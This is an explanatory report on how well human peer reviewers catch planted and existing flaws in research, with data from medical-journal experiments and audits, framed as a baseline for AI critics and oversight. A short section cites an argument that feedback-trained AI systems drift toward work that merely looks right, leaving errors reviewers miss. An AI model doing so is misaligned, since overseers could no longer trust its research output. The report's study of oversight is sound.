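# How well peer review catches hidden flaws in research, and what that predicts for AI critics

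## What reviewers are asked to find, and how their success is measured

Peer review is the assessment of research by other researchers who know the field and had no part in the work. Journals and conferences use it to choose papers, and funding bodies use it to choose which plans to pay for. A reviewer is anyone who judges a manuscript or a proposal for one of these bodies. A manuscript reports research already done, while a proposal is a plan for research, such as a grant application, a clinical trial protocol or an experimental design.

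Catching flaws is only one of a reviewer's jobs. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how well reviewers do it, and in recent years they have given AI models similar tests.

### How review works

At a journal, an editor decides whether a submission deserves review and, if so, sends it to outside experts, often two or three. Each writes a report with comments and usually a recommendation. The editor then decides whether to publish the paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that a journal has no obligation to follow its reviewers' recommendations, and that an editor may weigh things unrelated to quality, such as whether the article suits the journal.

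Reviewing is mostly unpaid and fairly quick. *Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 308 reviewers, who reported a median of four hours on a first review and two on a re-review. These are recollections from people recruited largely through social media, but earlier surveys listed in *A billion-dollar donation* found roughly similar averages, between 5 and 8.5 hours. The time from invitation to finished review is much longer, with a median of 16.4 days cited by The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a publishing blog. A few hours is enough for a close reading and a written report, but rarely enough to redo the analysis.

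Conferences do the same for many papers at once, on a fixed schedule, and many of the reviewers have papers of their own under review. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to rate each paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, to give an overall score from 1 to 6, and to state their confidence from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who choose the top confidence level state that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully. Those who choose level 3, "fairly confident", state that these details "were not carefully checked". Senior researchers called area chairs turn the reviews into decisions. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), NeurIPS also asks them to separate critical concerns, such as a possibly incorrect proof, from ones that authors can ignore. Area chairs may overrule even unanimous reviewers if they justify the decision at length.

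Grant reviewers judge research proposals. Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, call peer review the de facto way of choosing which research to fund since the Second World War. The number of reviewers and the time they spend vary considerably. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025), in *Registered report protocol*, describe data from four Norwegian funders where two to nine reviewers scored each application. According to interviews reported in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, outside experts spent between a few hours and several days on each application.

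The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, describes its two-level review of funding applications in *The Peer Review Process*. A panel of scientists first judges scientific merit. Its members give preliminary scores, a primary reviewer presents the application at a meeting, and the panel discusses and rescores it. An advisory council then considers how well the project fits the funder's mission. The council only makes recommendations, and the director of the institute that would fund the project makes the decision (NIH Center for Scientific Review, 2022). According to the University of Arizona's *NIH Peer Review Process*, the whole sequence takes nine to ten months.

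Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which covers most applications due since January 2025, panel members ask whether the controls are appropriate, the sample is large enough and the analysis plan is sound. They also judge importance, feasibility and the team's expertise. They consider all of this when giving one overall score for likely impact, and an application can score well without being strong in every area.

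Neither a score nor a decision shows what the reviewers noticed. An editor may read about a flaw and publish the paper anyway, and a panel may turn down a badly flawed proposal because the topic didn't interest its members. The only way to know whether reviewers caught a particular flaw is to read what they wrote.

### Four flaws in one small proposal

Suppose a team of psychologists wants to know whether an afternoon nap helps people remember new words. The team will recruit 60 students and teach them all the same 40 foreign words at noon. Then 30 students, picked at random, will nap in a quiet sleep laboratory while the other 30 stay awake in a busy classroom. At three o'clock all the students will take the same test, each in the room where they spent the afternoon. The team will leave out students who "did not follow the instructions properly" and compare the average scores of "the two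 groups of 35". If the difference is not statistically significant, the team will conclude that naps do nothing for memory.

The rooms are a confound, meaning a second difference between the compared conditions that could itself explain the result. If the nappers score higher, the reason could be sleep or a quiet place to take the test, and the data can't be used to tell which. Each sentence about the rooms is fine by itself, so a reviewer finds the problem only by asking what else could make the scores differ. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on proposals for machine-learning experiments, uses the same notion. In its "confounded comparison", the setup changes another factor along with the intended one.

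The group sizes are a discrepancy, meaning two statements or numbers in one document that cannot both be true. Two groups of 35 would need 70 students, not 60. A reviewer can spot this without knowing any psychology, though in a real proposal the two numbers might be ten pages apart.

The flaw in the exclusion rule is an omission. The paper doesn't say who decides that a student broke the instructions, on what evidence, or whether they decide before or after seeing the scores. A team that decides afterwards can drop the nappers who did badly, perhaps without quite realising it. Nothing in the text is false, so the reviewer has to notice that information is missing. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) makes the same distinction when describing errors put into psychology papers, separating omissions, where information is deleted, from mistakes that are inserted.

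The design also cannot support the conclusion. With 30 students in each group, a standard significance test would miss a modest benefit more often than it would find one, so a non-significant result is roughly what the team should expect even if naps help a little. To argue that an effect is absent, the team would need a method designed for that, such as an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

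A careful reader could find all four of these flaws in the plan. Others arise only once the study is run. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* describes two rounds of review, one of the plan and one of the finished report. In the first, reviewers check the controls, the rules for excluding data, the sample size and whether the authors mean to read a null result as proof of absence. In the second, they check whether the authors kept to the plan, whether the built-in quality checks succeeded, and whether the evidence justifies the conclusions. If nearly every student in the nap study remembered all 40 words, for example, the test would have been too easy to show any difference between the groups, and no reviewer of the proposal could have known for certain that this would happen.

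A reviewer who sees only the finished manuscript can also miss problems that the original plan would reveal. If the psychologists choose an exclusion rule after seeing the scores, they can still describe it as a precise criterion, and the reviewer cannot tell that they chose it afterward.

A missed flaw also becomes harder to fix as a study progresses. If a reviewer objects to the two rooms at the proposal stage, the team has to rewrite one sentence. If the reviewer raises the same objection to the manuscript, the team has to run the study again. PCI Registered Reports usually wouldn't require a rerun. When its reviewers find a flaw in an approved plan at the second stage, the most that is likely to happen, except in very rare cases, is that the authors discuss it as a limitation.

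### Counting hits and false alarms

The obvious measure of a reviewer is the detection rate, the share of known flaws that the reviewer reports. An evaluation also needs to measure false alarms. A false alarm is a reported flaw that is not a flaw or, when the reviewer judges the whole document, a sound document judged unsound.

Suppose the nap proposal has ten features worth checking: the four flaws and six sound choices, including the random assignment and the shared word list. Three hypothetical reviewers read it.

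| Reviewer | Flaws reported (of 4) | Detection rate | Sound features objected to (of 6) | False alarms as a share of all objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 3 | 75% | 1 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Objects to everything | 4 | 100% | 6 | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Objects to nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | no objections |

A reviewer who objects to everything would have a perfect detection rate but would be useless, because the review would be the same whatever the team had proposed. This is a practical problem for AI models because they can produce objections with almost no effort. A study that reports only how many errors a model found doesn't show how many sound passages the model also objected to. Litvak, for example, notes that the benchmark did not measure false alarms.

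Studies that count false alarms do so in different ways. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tested an AI error checker on published AI papers, reports "precision", the share of flagged issues that are real mistakes. The last column of the table gives the opposite measure; the careful reader's precision is 75%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) instead gave AI reviewers papers with no errors added and had a panel judge which of their objections were clearly false. The panel is necessary because a published paper may already contain mistakes of its own.

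Such percentages also depend on how many flaws the document contains. If the psychologists fixed all four flaws and the careful reader again raised the one mistaken objection, that reader's share of false alarms would rise from 25% to 100% with no change in skill. Rates from studies with different mixtures of sound and flawed material are therefore not directly comparable.

The detection rate also depends on how strictly the marker judges whether a comment identifies a flaw. If a reviewer writes that "the control condition seems weak", a generous marker might count that as finding the confound when a strict one would not, and so will get a higher rate from the same reports.

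### Working without a complete list of flaws

An ordinary review can't show what share of flaws the reviewer caught, because nobody has a full list of them. If a reviewer of a real proposal reports three problems, that might be three out of four or three out of twelve. A reviewer who doesn't mention a flaw may have missed it or thought it too small to mention. Researchers have found several ways around these problems, each with drawbacks.

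One method is to plant errors, which are flaws that an experimenter adds to a document on purpose in order to know what there is to find. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a typical case: a journal took three published trial reports, removed the authors' names, added major errors and gave the reports to its own reviewers. This produces a true detection rate, but only for the planted errors. The rate in *To Err Is Human* likewise leaves out any mistakes that the papers already contained. Another weakness is that planted errors may be cruder or subtler than the ones scientists make, which will raise or lower the rate. Ebadian and colleagues use a variant in which the model sees the original proposal beside the altered one and must pick the sounder, so it cannot succeed by objecting to everything.

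Other researchers audit a set of papers for flaws that were already there, then check whether the reviewers had reported them. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study that compared the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials with what peer reviewers had identified. Using real flaws is a large advantage, but the list includes only those the auditors found. An audit that starts from published versions can also miss the reviewers' successes, because authors repaired some flaws on request and editors rejected other papers outright. Another way to compile the list is from the reviewers' own reports. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) scores a candidate AI reviewer against the combined valid points of a paper's three human reviewers, so the AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a flaw that all three overlooked.

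Comparing independent reviews of the same document doesn't require a list of flaws. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than between reviewers. It measures consistency, not accuracy, so two reviewers who both miss the confound in the nap study can agree perfectly. Not all disagreement is bad. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that reviewers bring different expertise, and that very high agreement could mean a panel is too uniform to see everything.

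Finally, researchers can test aids to review in randomised trials. They randomly assign some reviewers to receive an aid, such as training or a checklist based on a reporting guideline (a list of items that a study report or protocol must contain), and compare the results with those of reviewers working as usual. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the aided reviewers were better to begin with. The trials of training, mentoring and feedback collected in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* measured the quality of the review report, but a report can be courteous, thorough and well argued and still miss the fatal flaw. Some trials instead plant errors in a paper and count how many each group finds.

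### Why builders of AI critics care

An AI critic is an AI model asked to find flaws in work done by people or other AI systems. Interest in such critics has grown because AI systems now do research, including research on AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes frontier models as already helping to develop their successors. Some developers also hope to hand over much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The results then have to be checked. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith treats having humans evaluate the work directly as one baseline, and having AI help them, known as "scalable oversight", as the way to extend it. The peer-review record is evidence of how good that baseline is.

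In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) compare the humans in a late stage of automated research to a funding body that evaluates what a grant has produced. They argue that training on human feedback pushes AI systems towards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This is an argument, not a measurement, but if they are right, the kinds of error reviewers miss matter more than their average score. An AI critic that learns from human judgements may also learn to miss the same errors.

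Ebadian and colleagues want critics to criticise, rank or filter experiments before anyone runs them. Evidence about human reviewers is thinnest at that stage. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues found few large experiments on how to improve grant review. They caution that results from earlier randomised trials, which concentrated on journals, do not always carry over to funding.

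## Experiments that planted errors in manuscripts

In the 1990s, medical journals took up the method of planting errors. Their editors had manuscripts to alter and hundreds of reviewers on file, and some suspected that the reviews they were getting weren't very good. All the experiments described here used manuscripts rather than proposals.

### How many errors reviewers found

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a manuscript about a fictitious placebo-controlled trial of propranolol, a heart drug, for acute migraine, and put ten major and thirteen minor errors in it. They sent it to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and got 203 reviews back. Of the 199 reviewers who gave a verdict, 117 recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance. Those who recommended rejection found 39.1% of the major errors on average, compared with 29.6%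 for those who recommended revision and 17.3% for those who recommended acceptance. The average for all 199 was about 34%. Reviewers did worse on the minor errors, and even those who recommended rejection found only a quarter of them.

*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, Gale and Martyn, 1998), published the same year, instead used a real paper that a general medical journal had already accepted. The experimenters introduced eight weaknesses into the paper and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses.

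The experiment used five groups to test whether anonymity changes how carefully people review. Two groups saw the authors' names and two didn't, and one group in each pair had to sign its reports. The fifth group didn't know it was part of a study. It got the paper in the journal's usual way, with the authors' names visible and an invitation to comment anonymously. None of these conditions made a detectable difference to the number of weaknesses reviewers found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1.

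Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran the largest of these experiments at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, mainly to test two kinds of reviewer training. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, they took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The trials compared ways of organising clinical work, in areas such as medical records and communication, so reviewers from any branch of medicine could follow them. Reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart, and had three weeks to review each, with the journal's standard guidance. They weren't paid, and they knew the papers were part of a study.

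Two researchers then independently counted the planted errors mentioned in each review, without knowing who had written it or which group the reviewer was in. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, so inconsistent counting can't explain much of the result.

In a second article on the trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The trial had 607 participants, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on predatory publishing and peer review.

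| Experiment | Planted errors counted | Mean number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, all verdicts | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Baxt and colleagues, accepters only | 10 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Baxt and colleagues, revisers only | 10 | 3.0 | 30% |
| Baxt and colleagues, rejecters only | 10 | 3.9 | 39% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| *BMJ* trial, paper 1 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
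| *BMJ* trial, paper 2, all reviewers | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| *BMJ* trial, paper 2, untrained reviewers | 9 | 2.13 | 24% |
| *BMJ* trial, paper 3, all reviewers | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |
| *BMJ* trial, paper 3, untrained reviewers | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |

I don't think the three *BMJ* averages show that reviewers improved with practice.

Two of the three groups received short training after the first paper, which temporarily raised the number of errors they found, so the averages for papers 2 and 3 mix trained and untrained reviewers. Weaker reviewers also tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who reviewed at least one more. The untrained group is the best one to compare with the other experiments, and its counts did not rise steadily.

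Individual reviewers also varied widely. On the first *BMJ* paper, the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical reviewer was from the average) was 1.9 errors. If all the reviewers had been equally able and thorough, and each had a 29% chance of finding any one of the nine errors, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been the square root of 9 × 0.29 × 0.71. That is about 1.4, or a little less if some errors were easier to find than others. The actual variance (the square of the standard deviation) was about twice what this model predicts, so a reviewer who found one error was more likely to find another. Either some reviewers were much better than others or some put in much more work, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

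### Which errors they missed

In all three *BMJ* papers, the error that reviewers found most often was biased randomisation. Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable, and it fails if, for example, a doctor can work out which treatment the next patient will get and hold back sicker patients. Biased randomisation is one of the most serious flaws a randomised trial can have, and textbooks on trials discuss it at length, but many reviewers did not mention it. In each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

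Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors in the context of a study, which would include a weak case for running the trial. A plausible reason is that such errors have no fixed place in the text. A reviewer of a trial knows to look for the paragraph on randomisation and has a standard to judge it by, but papers have no paragraph on why the study might have been unnecessary.

The migraine experiment showed a similar gap for a more serious flaw. The results of the invented trial did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers did not report this. The last flaw in the nap proposal was of the same sort. To catch it, a reviewer has to check whether the results give reason to believe the conclusions. That is arguably the main thing a reader wants from peer review, and most of these reviewers either didn't do it or did it and didn't write it down.

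### The same errors with a different result

Two experiments suggest that a detection rate such as 30% depends on what the paper concludes, as well as on the reviewers and the kind of error.

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) planted the same errors in two versions of a report of a randomised trial and divided the versions among 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. One version reported that the treatment worked and the other that it made no difference, but they were otherwise the same, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 planted errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. They also gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the two methods sections were identical. Of those who reviewed the positive version, 97% recommended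 publishing it, compared with 80% for the no-difference version.

Some of the extra vigilance may have been reasonable. A trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, and reviewers who check for this may notice other problems. The higher marks for identical methods are harder to justify.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, had found something similar in psychology. Mahoney sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal versions of a manuscript with the same experimental procedure but different results. The results supported the view that most of the reviewers held, contradicted it, were mixed, or were left out. Reviewers judged the manuscript much more harshly when the results went against their views. The manuscript also contained an unintended mistake, which about 71% of the reviewers with unwelcome results spotted, compared with 25% of those with welcome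 ones. The groups were small, so the percentages are imprecise, and the comparison was unplanned. But no experimenter chose this mistake for being easy or hard to find, which can be a problem with planted errors.

Both results are consistent with people looking harder for flaws when they dislike a conclusion. If so, flaws are most likely to survive review in papers that report what the reviewers expected. It isn't clear how far this applies to proposals. A proposal has no results, which removes one cause of uneven scrutiny, but reviewers can still like or dislike its hypothesis.

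Hiding the authors' names seems to have a different effect. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, it did not change how many weaknesses reviewers found, but it cut the odds that they recommended rejection by about half, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, and 1.0 would mean no effect. Okike, Hug and colleagues (2016) found a shift in the opposite direction with more eminent authors. Henry, in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, reported that they gave 119 reviewers for an orthopaedic journal the same mock manuscript, but showed only half of them the names of its two supposed authors, both prominent surgeons. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The two findings are compatible if famous names help a paper and ordinary names don't. In either case, a change in the verdict is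 poor evidence that reviewers noticed different things.

The language of a manuscript may also affect how reviewers judge it. Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson (1994) sent two short invented manuscripts with common methodological flaws to Scandinavian reviewers, who each read one in English and the other in their own language. Reviewers tended to rate the English versions higher, clearly so for one of the two manuscripts. They scored overall quality, so the experiment doesn't give a detection rate to compare with the other experiments.

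### A flawed paper sent to 304 journals

The experiments described so far tested individual reviewers, but *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (Bohannon, 2013) tested whole journals. Bohannon, a journalist writing for *Science*, submitted versions of an invented paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper claimed that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells.

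Its central flaw was a confound. The treated cells received the molecule dissolved in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol, but the control cells did not receive that liquid. Alcohol harms cells, so the experiment couldn't show that the molecule did anything. The paper claimed that higher doses had larger effects, but its graph showed the same modest effect at every dose, which was a strong hint that the molecule wasn't the cause. The paper also used a second experiment to claim that the molecule made cells more sensitive to radiation, but the control cells in that experiment had not received any radiation.

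By the time Bohannon wrote up the results, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The others had either stopped responding or not yet decided. About 60% of the decisions came with no sign that anyone had reviewed the paper. Of the 106 journals that showed signs of review, about 70% accepted it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that pointed out any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

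These numbers are weak evidence of how well reviewers detect flaws, because most of the journals may not have had a reviewer. Many came from a list of publishers suspected of taking fees without doing any review, and Bohannon did not submit the paper to subscription journals for comparison. Of the 106 journals that showed signs of review, 36 (34%) noticed a scientific problem. This rate isn't comparable to those in the table, because a journal counted as successful if its reviewers noticed any one of several gross errors, which is much easier than finding a particular one. The 16 acceptances are more informative, because in those cases a reviewer caught the flaw and the journal published the paper, or would have published it, regardless.

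### Did reviewers see more than they reported?

The most serious objection to all these counts is that a reviewer may stop listing flaws once the paper clearly should be rejected. The count would then understate how many flaws the reviewer noticed or could have found.

Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, has described doing this as a reviewer in one experiment, while unaware that the paper was a test. Greenhalgh wrote to *Times Higher Education* in 2015 after Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, had cited the experiment, which used eight planted errors, as evidence that peer review doesn't work. Greenhalgh's review listed three fatal flaws, and a covering letter said that the paper would probably never be publishable and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. Greenhalgh suspects that many others did the same, and argues that the journal was treating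 review as a technical search for errors when it is a matter of judgement.

This is a good objection, and Schroter and colleagues raise it about their own trial. A busy reviewer has no reason to list nine major errors when three are enough to justify rejection. Most reviewers in the *BMJ* trial did recommend rejection. That was the right verdict on such flawed papers, and it was enough for an editor who only needed to know whether to publish them.

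But early stopping can't fully explain the low error counts. Reviewers who recommend acceptance or revision have no reason to leave out a major error, and those who want a revision need to mention it so the authors can fix it. If early stopping were the main cause, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported the fewest errors, but they reported the most in both the migraine experiment and the *BMJ* trial.

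The migraine figures also give a rough upper limit on the share of major errors that reviewers noticed. The 82 reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision reported an average of about 27% of them. If all 117 reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed all ten, including those they didn't report, the average for the whole group would be 70%. For the average to be 60%, the rejecters would need to have noticed about 83% of the major errors and reported fewer than half of those. Some surely did something like that, but it is hard to believe that the typical rejecter did.

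This calculation is also biased, because finding errors is part of what makes a reviewer reject a paper. The reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision therefore tend to be those who missed more errors, and their 27% is too low an estimate for the average reviewer. If every reviewer had written down every error they noticed, the rate would probably have been above the 34% that Baxt and colleagues counted and well below 70%.

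Greenhalgh's own review listed three flaws. Reviewers in the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, which also used eight planted errors, reported two on average. If most of them had stopped after three flaws, all of them planted, the average would have been close to three, so many must have reported one or none. A reviewer who wants a paper rejected quickly should also start with its worst flaw. Early stopping therefore doesn't easily explain why 68% of the migraine reviewers didn't mention that the results failed to support the conclusions.

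An experimenter could largely remove the problem by planting only one serious error in an otherwise sound paper, or by asking reviewers to list every flaw they could find, but the large counting experiments did neither.

### Were the reviewers and the errors typical?

People who agree to take part in a study of reviewing may be unusually conscientious. In the *BMJ* trial, 609 of the 1,256 reviewers whom the researchers assessed agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued, and had recommended rejection less often (58% against 70%). If people who drop out are worse at finding errors, those who never signed up may be worse too, and the published rates would then be too high for the journal's reviewers as a whole. But a journal only receives reviews from people who agree to write them, so the rate among willing reviewers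 is closer to what an editor gets.

Reviewers might also behave differently when they know they are in a study, trying harder because someone is watching or less hard because no real paper depends on them. The fifth group in the experiment by Godlee and colleagues provides a test of this, because its members believed they were writing an ordinary review. They did not do detectably better or worse than the reviewers who knew about the study. With only about 44 reports per group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but a large one is unlikely.

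The *BMJ* reviewers seem to have worked fast. They spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to figures collected in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, about half the four-hour median in the survey by LeBlanc and colleagues. The two samples are very different, and a hopeless paper may take less time to review. Still, the reviewers may have missed some errors because they rushed more than they would have with a real submission. A few reviewers also searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them concluded that the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder.

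It is harder to tell whether the errors were typical. Schroter and colleagues accept that the journal would not normally send out papers this poor for review. Reviewers can reach the right verdict more easily when a paper has many errors. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, and the chances are independent, the probability of finding at least one is about 95%, compared with 29% for a paper with one error. Because some reviewers found far more errors than others, the real figure for nine errors is lower than 95%, but still well above 29%. A reviewer who correctly rejects a paper with nine major errors might well recommend accepting a paper that has only one of them.

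The planted errors were less conspicuous in the experiment by Emerson and colleagues. Reviewers found fewer than one each on average, whichever version they read, and the great majority recommended publication. Another experimenter might have chosen harder or easier errors, so this doesn't establish a general detection rate for subtle errors, but it does show that the rate can fall below the 25% to 35% range.

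Experiments with planted errors can also make reviewers look worse than they are, because reviewers get no credit for reporting real weaknesses in the original paper. We can't tell from Greenhalgh's letter whether the three fatal flaws were on the experimenters' list. Godlee and colleagues used a paper that a journal had already accepted, so earlier reviewers had presumably dealt with some of its original problems, but not necessarily all.

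### What nobody counted

These experiments provide almost no evidence about false alarms. Every reviewer in the *BMJ* trial received badly damaged papers, so rejection was always the right answer. In the second round, 92% and 84% of reviewers in the two trained groups recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers, but we can't tell whether training made them better at judging papers or only harsher.

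The same gap affects the detection rates. Suppose half of the reviewers object to the randomisation in an altered paper, which looks like a detection rate of 50%. If 15% would also have objected to the sound randomisation in the original, the planted error accounts for only 35 percentage points. To measure this, the experimenters would have needed to send the unaltered paper to a second group of reviewers and count the objections to the same passages. Neither Godlee and colleagues nor Schroter and colleagues included such a group, although both teams started from real papers and so had the unaltered versions.

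## Audits of flaws that were already there

Audits look for mistakes that authors made themselves rather than ones an experimenter planted. Most have examined manuscripts or published papers, and a few have examined plans.

### Thirty-nine discrepancies in one paper

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave 260 people in seven countries a published paper and asked them to look for discrepancies in its tables and figures. The paper reported STAR-heart, a study of stem-cell treatment for heart failure with 191 treated patients and 200 controls. The paper had already been checked more than most. It had passed peer review, and when critics complained after publication, the journal re-examined it, obtained another statistical review and let it stand.

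Two of the discrepancies take only arithmetic to find. The paper gave 18.1% as the share of the 200 controls who had a lesion in a certain coronary artery. But 36 patients would be 18.0% and 37 would be 18.5%, so no whole number of patients gives 18.1%. In another table, the controls' average oxygen uptake fell by 7 ml per minute, from 1546 to 1539, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

Neither number proves that anyone made up data. If the researchers had no record of that artery for one control, the percentage would be 36 out of 199, or 18.1%. An average change can also differ from the difference between two averages if some patients missed the second measurement. But the authors should then have reported the missing data, so a reader who noticed either number would have had good reason to ask about it.

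On average, the readers found 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. The best reader found 26. Most readers (82%) missed even the most commonly noticed discrepancy, a difference between the two groups' heart function at the start. Nobody noticed that the paper implied a patient had a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure severity scale that has no negative values. The scoring was also generous, because a reader who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in it.

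These readers were not typical reviewers. Half were medical students, the median age was 23, and only 9% were consultants or professors. Readers reported spending a median of 20 minutes, though 36% didn't give a time. Many also seem not to have kept to the task. When Cole and colleagues later asked readers what they had been doing, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables.

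Experience and effort helped a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found 11.5% of the discrepancies. A reviewer with four hours would probably find more, but reviewers also have to judge the whole paper and usually aren't told to check the arithmetic.

### Discrepancies as a warning sign

In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015) tested whether slips like these are harmless. They paired each of 50 retracted trial reports with the unretracted trial report that preceded it in the same journal. They removed all signs of retraction, and three scientists searched the 100 reports for discrepancies without knowing which had been retracted. A fourth, senior scientist then joined them to decide which suspected discrepancies were real, and all four had to agree.

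The retracted reports had a median of 4 discrepancies, compared with 0 for the unretracted ones. At least one discrepancy appeared in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others. Journals had retracted almost half of the 50 retracted reports for misconduct and others for plagiarism or duplicate publication, so the discrepancies were often a sign of another problem rather than the reason for the retraction.

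Discrepancies would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone. A reader who flagged every report with three or more would catch 70% of the retracted reports and wrongly flag 34% of the unretracted ones. The study had equal numbers of each, but retractions are rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 trial reports deserve retraction. The rule would flag 14 of those 20, along with about 333 of the other 980. An editor could use it to decide which authors to ask for their data, which is roughly what Cole and colleagues recommend.

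The three scientists spent a median of 23 minutes on each report, about as long as the readers of the STAR-heart paper, but did far better. Of the 479 discrepancies on the final list, 299 were found by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two and 69 by all three. The senior scientist noticed the other 33. The average scientist therefore found about 221, or 46% of the list. The difference from 4.7% is partly an artefact, because a discrepancy usually got onto the list only if at least one of these scientists had found it. The scientists also had practice and were searching for nothing else, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

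The overlap between the scientists' findings gives a rough idea of how many discrepancies they all missed. On average, any two scientists had 95 discrepancies in common. So if one scientist found 221, a second found 95 of those, or 43%. If the second scientist also found 43% of all the discrepancies in the reports, and that came to 221, the total would be about 510. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The figure of 510 is probably too low, because some discrepancies are easier to find than others and two people will tend to find the same easy ones.

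The list for the STAR-heart paper was incomplete as well. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies after studying the paper at length, and their 260 readers found two more. An audit's detection rate is based only on the known flaws, so it will usually be higher than the share of all the paper's flaws that readers found.

These numbers also support pooling, which means counting a flaw as caught if any of several reviewers reports it. Three scientists working separately found about twice as many discrepancies between them as each found on average.

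### What review changed in 93 trial reports

Some journals publish each submitted version of a paper along with the reviews, so an auditor can see what changed. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports from such journals, looking for items required by CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials. A typical manuscript had two reviewers and two rounds of review.

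Most of the flaws in this audit were omissions. The table shows how many manuscripts initially lacked each item and how many of those had it by the end. The percentages are calculated from Hopewell and colleagues' counts.

| Item | Missing at submission | Added by the final version | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers generated the random sequence | 46 | 11 | 24% |
| How they concealed upcoming assignments | 59 | 9 | 15% |
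| Whether the study was blinded | 57 | 11 | 19% |
| How they chose the sample size | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 | 51% |

The second row matters most because poor concealment can bias the randomisation, and biased randomisation was the error that *BMJ* reviewers found most often in the planted-error trial. After peer review, 50 of the 93 reports still had no explanation of how the researchers concealed the assignments.

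Reviewers raised randomisation or blinding in 29 manuscripts, and the authors improved the text in 27 of them. This suggests the gaps survived mainly because reviewers didn't ask about them. Lack of time only partly explains this, since Hopewell's team needed just 15 to 20 minutes to check a report against the list.

The table may even overstate the reviewers' contribution. They mentioned trial registration in 11 manuscripts, but 22 added it, so at least half of those repairs must have come from someone else. Journal staff can check for a registration number without understanding the trial, which may be why this item has the highest repair rate. The journals did not usually publish their academic editors' comments, so it is hard to tell who prompted each repair.

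Reviewers were more useful on conclusions. In 27 manuscripts, they got authors to tone down a conclusion that went beyond the results. Hopewell and colleagues did not count the overstated conclusions that reviewers missed, so this finding doesn't conflict with the migraine experiment, where most reviewers missed a flaw of this kind.

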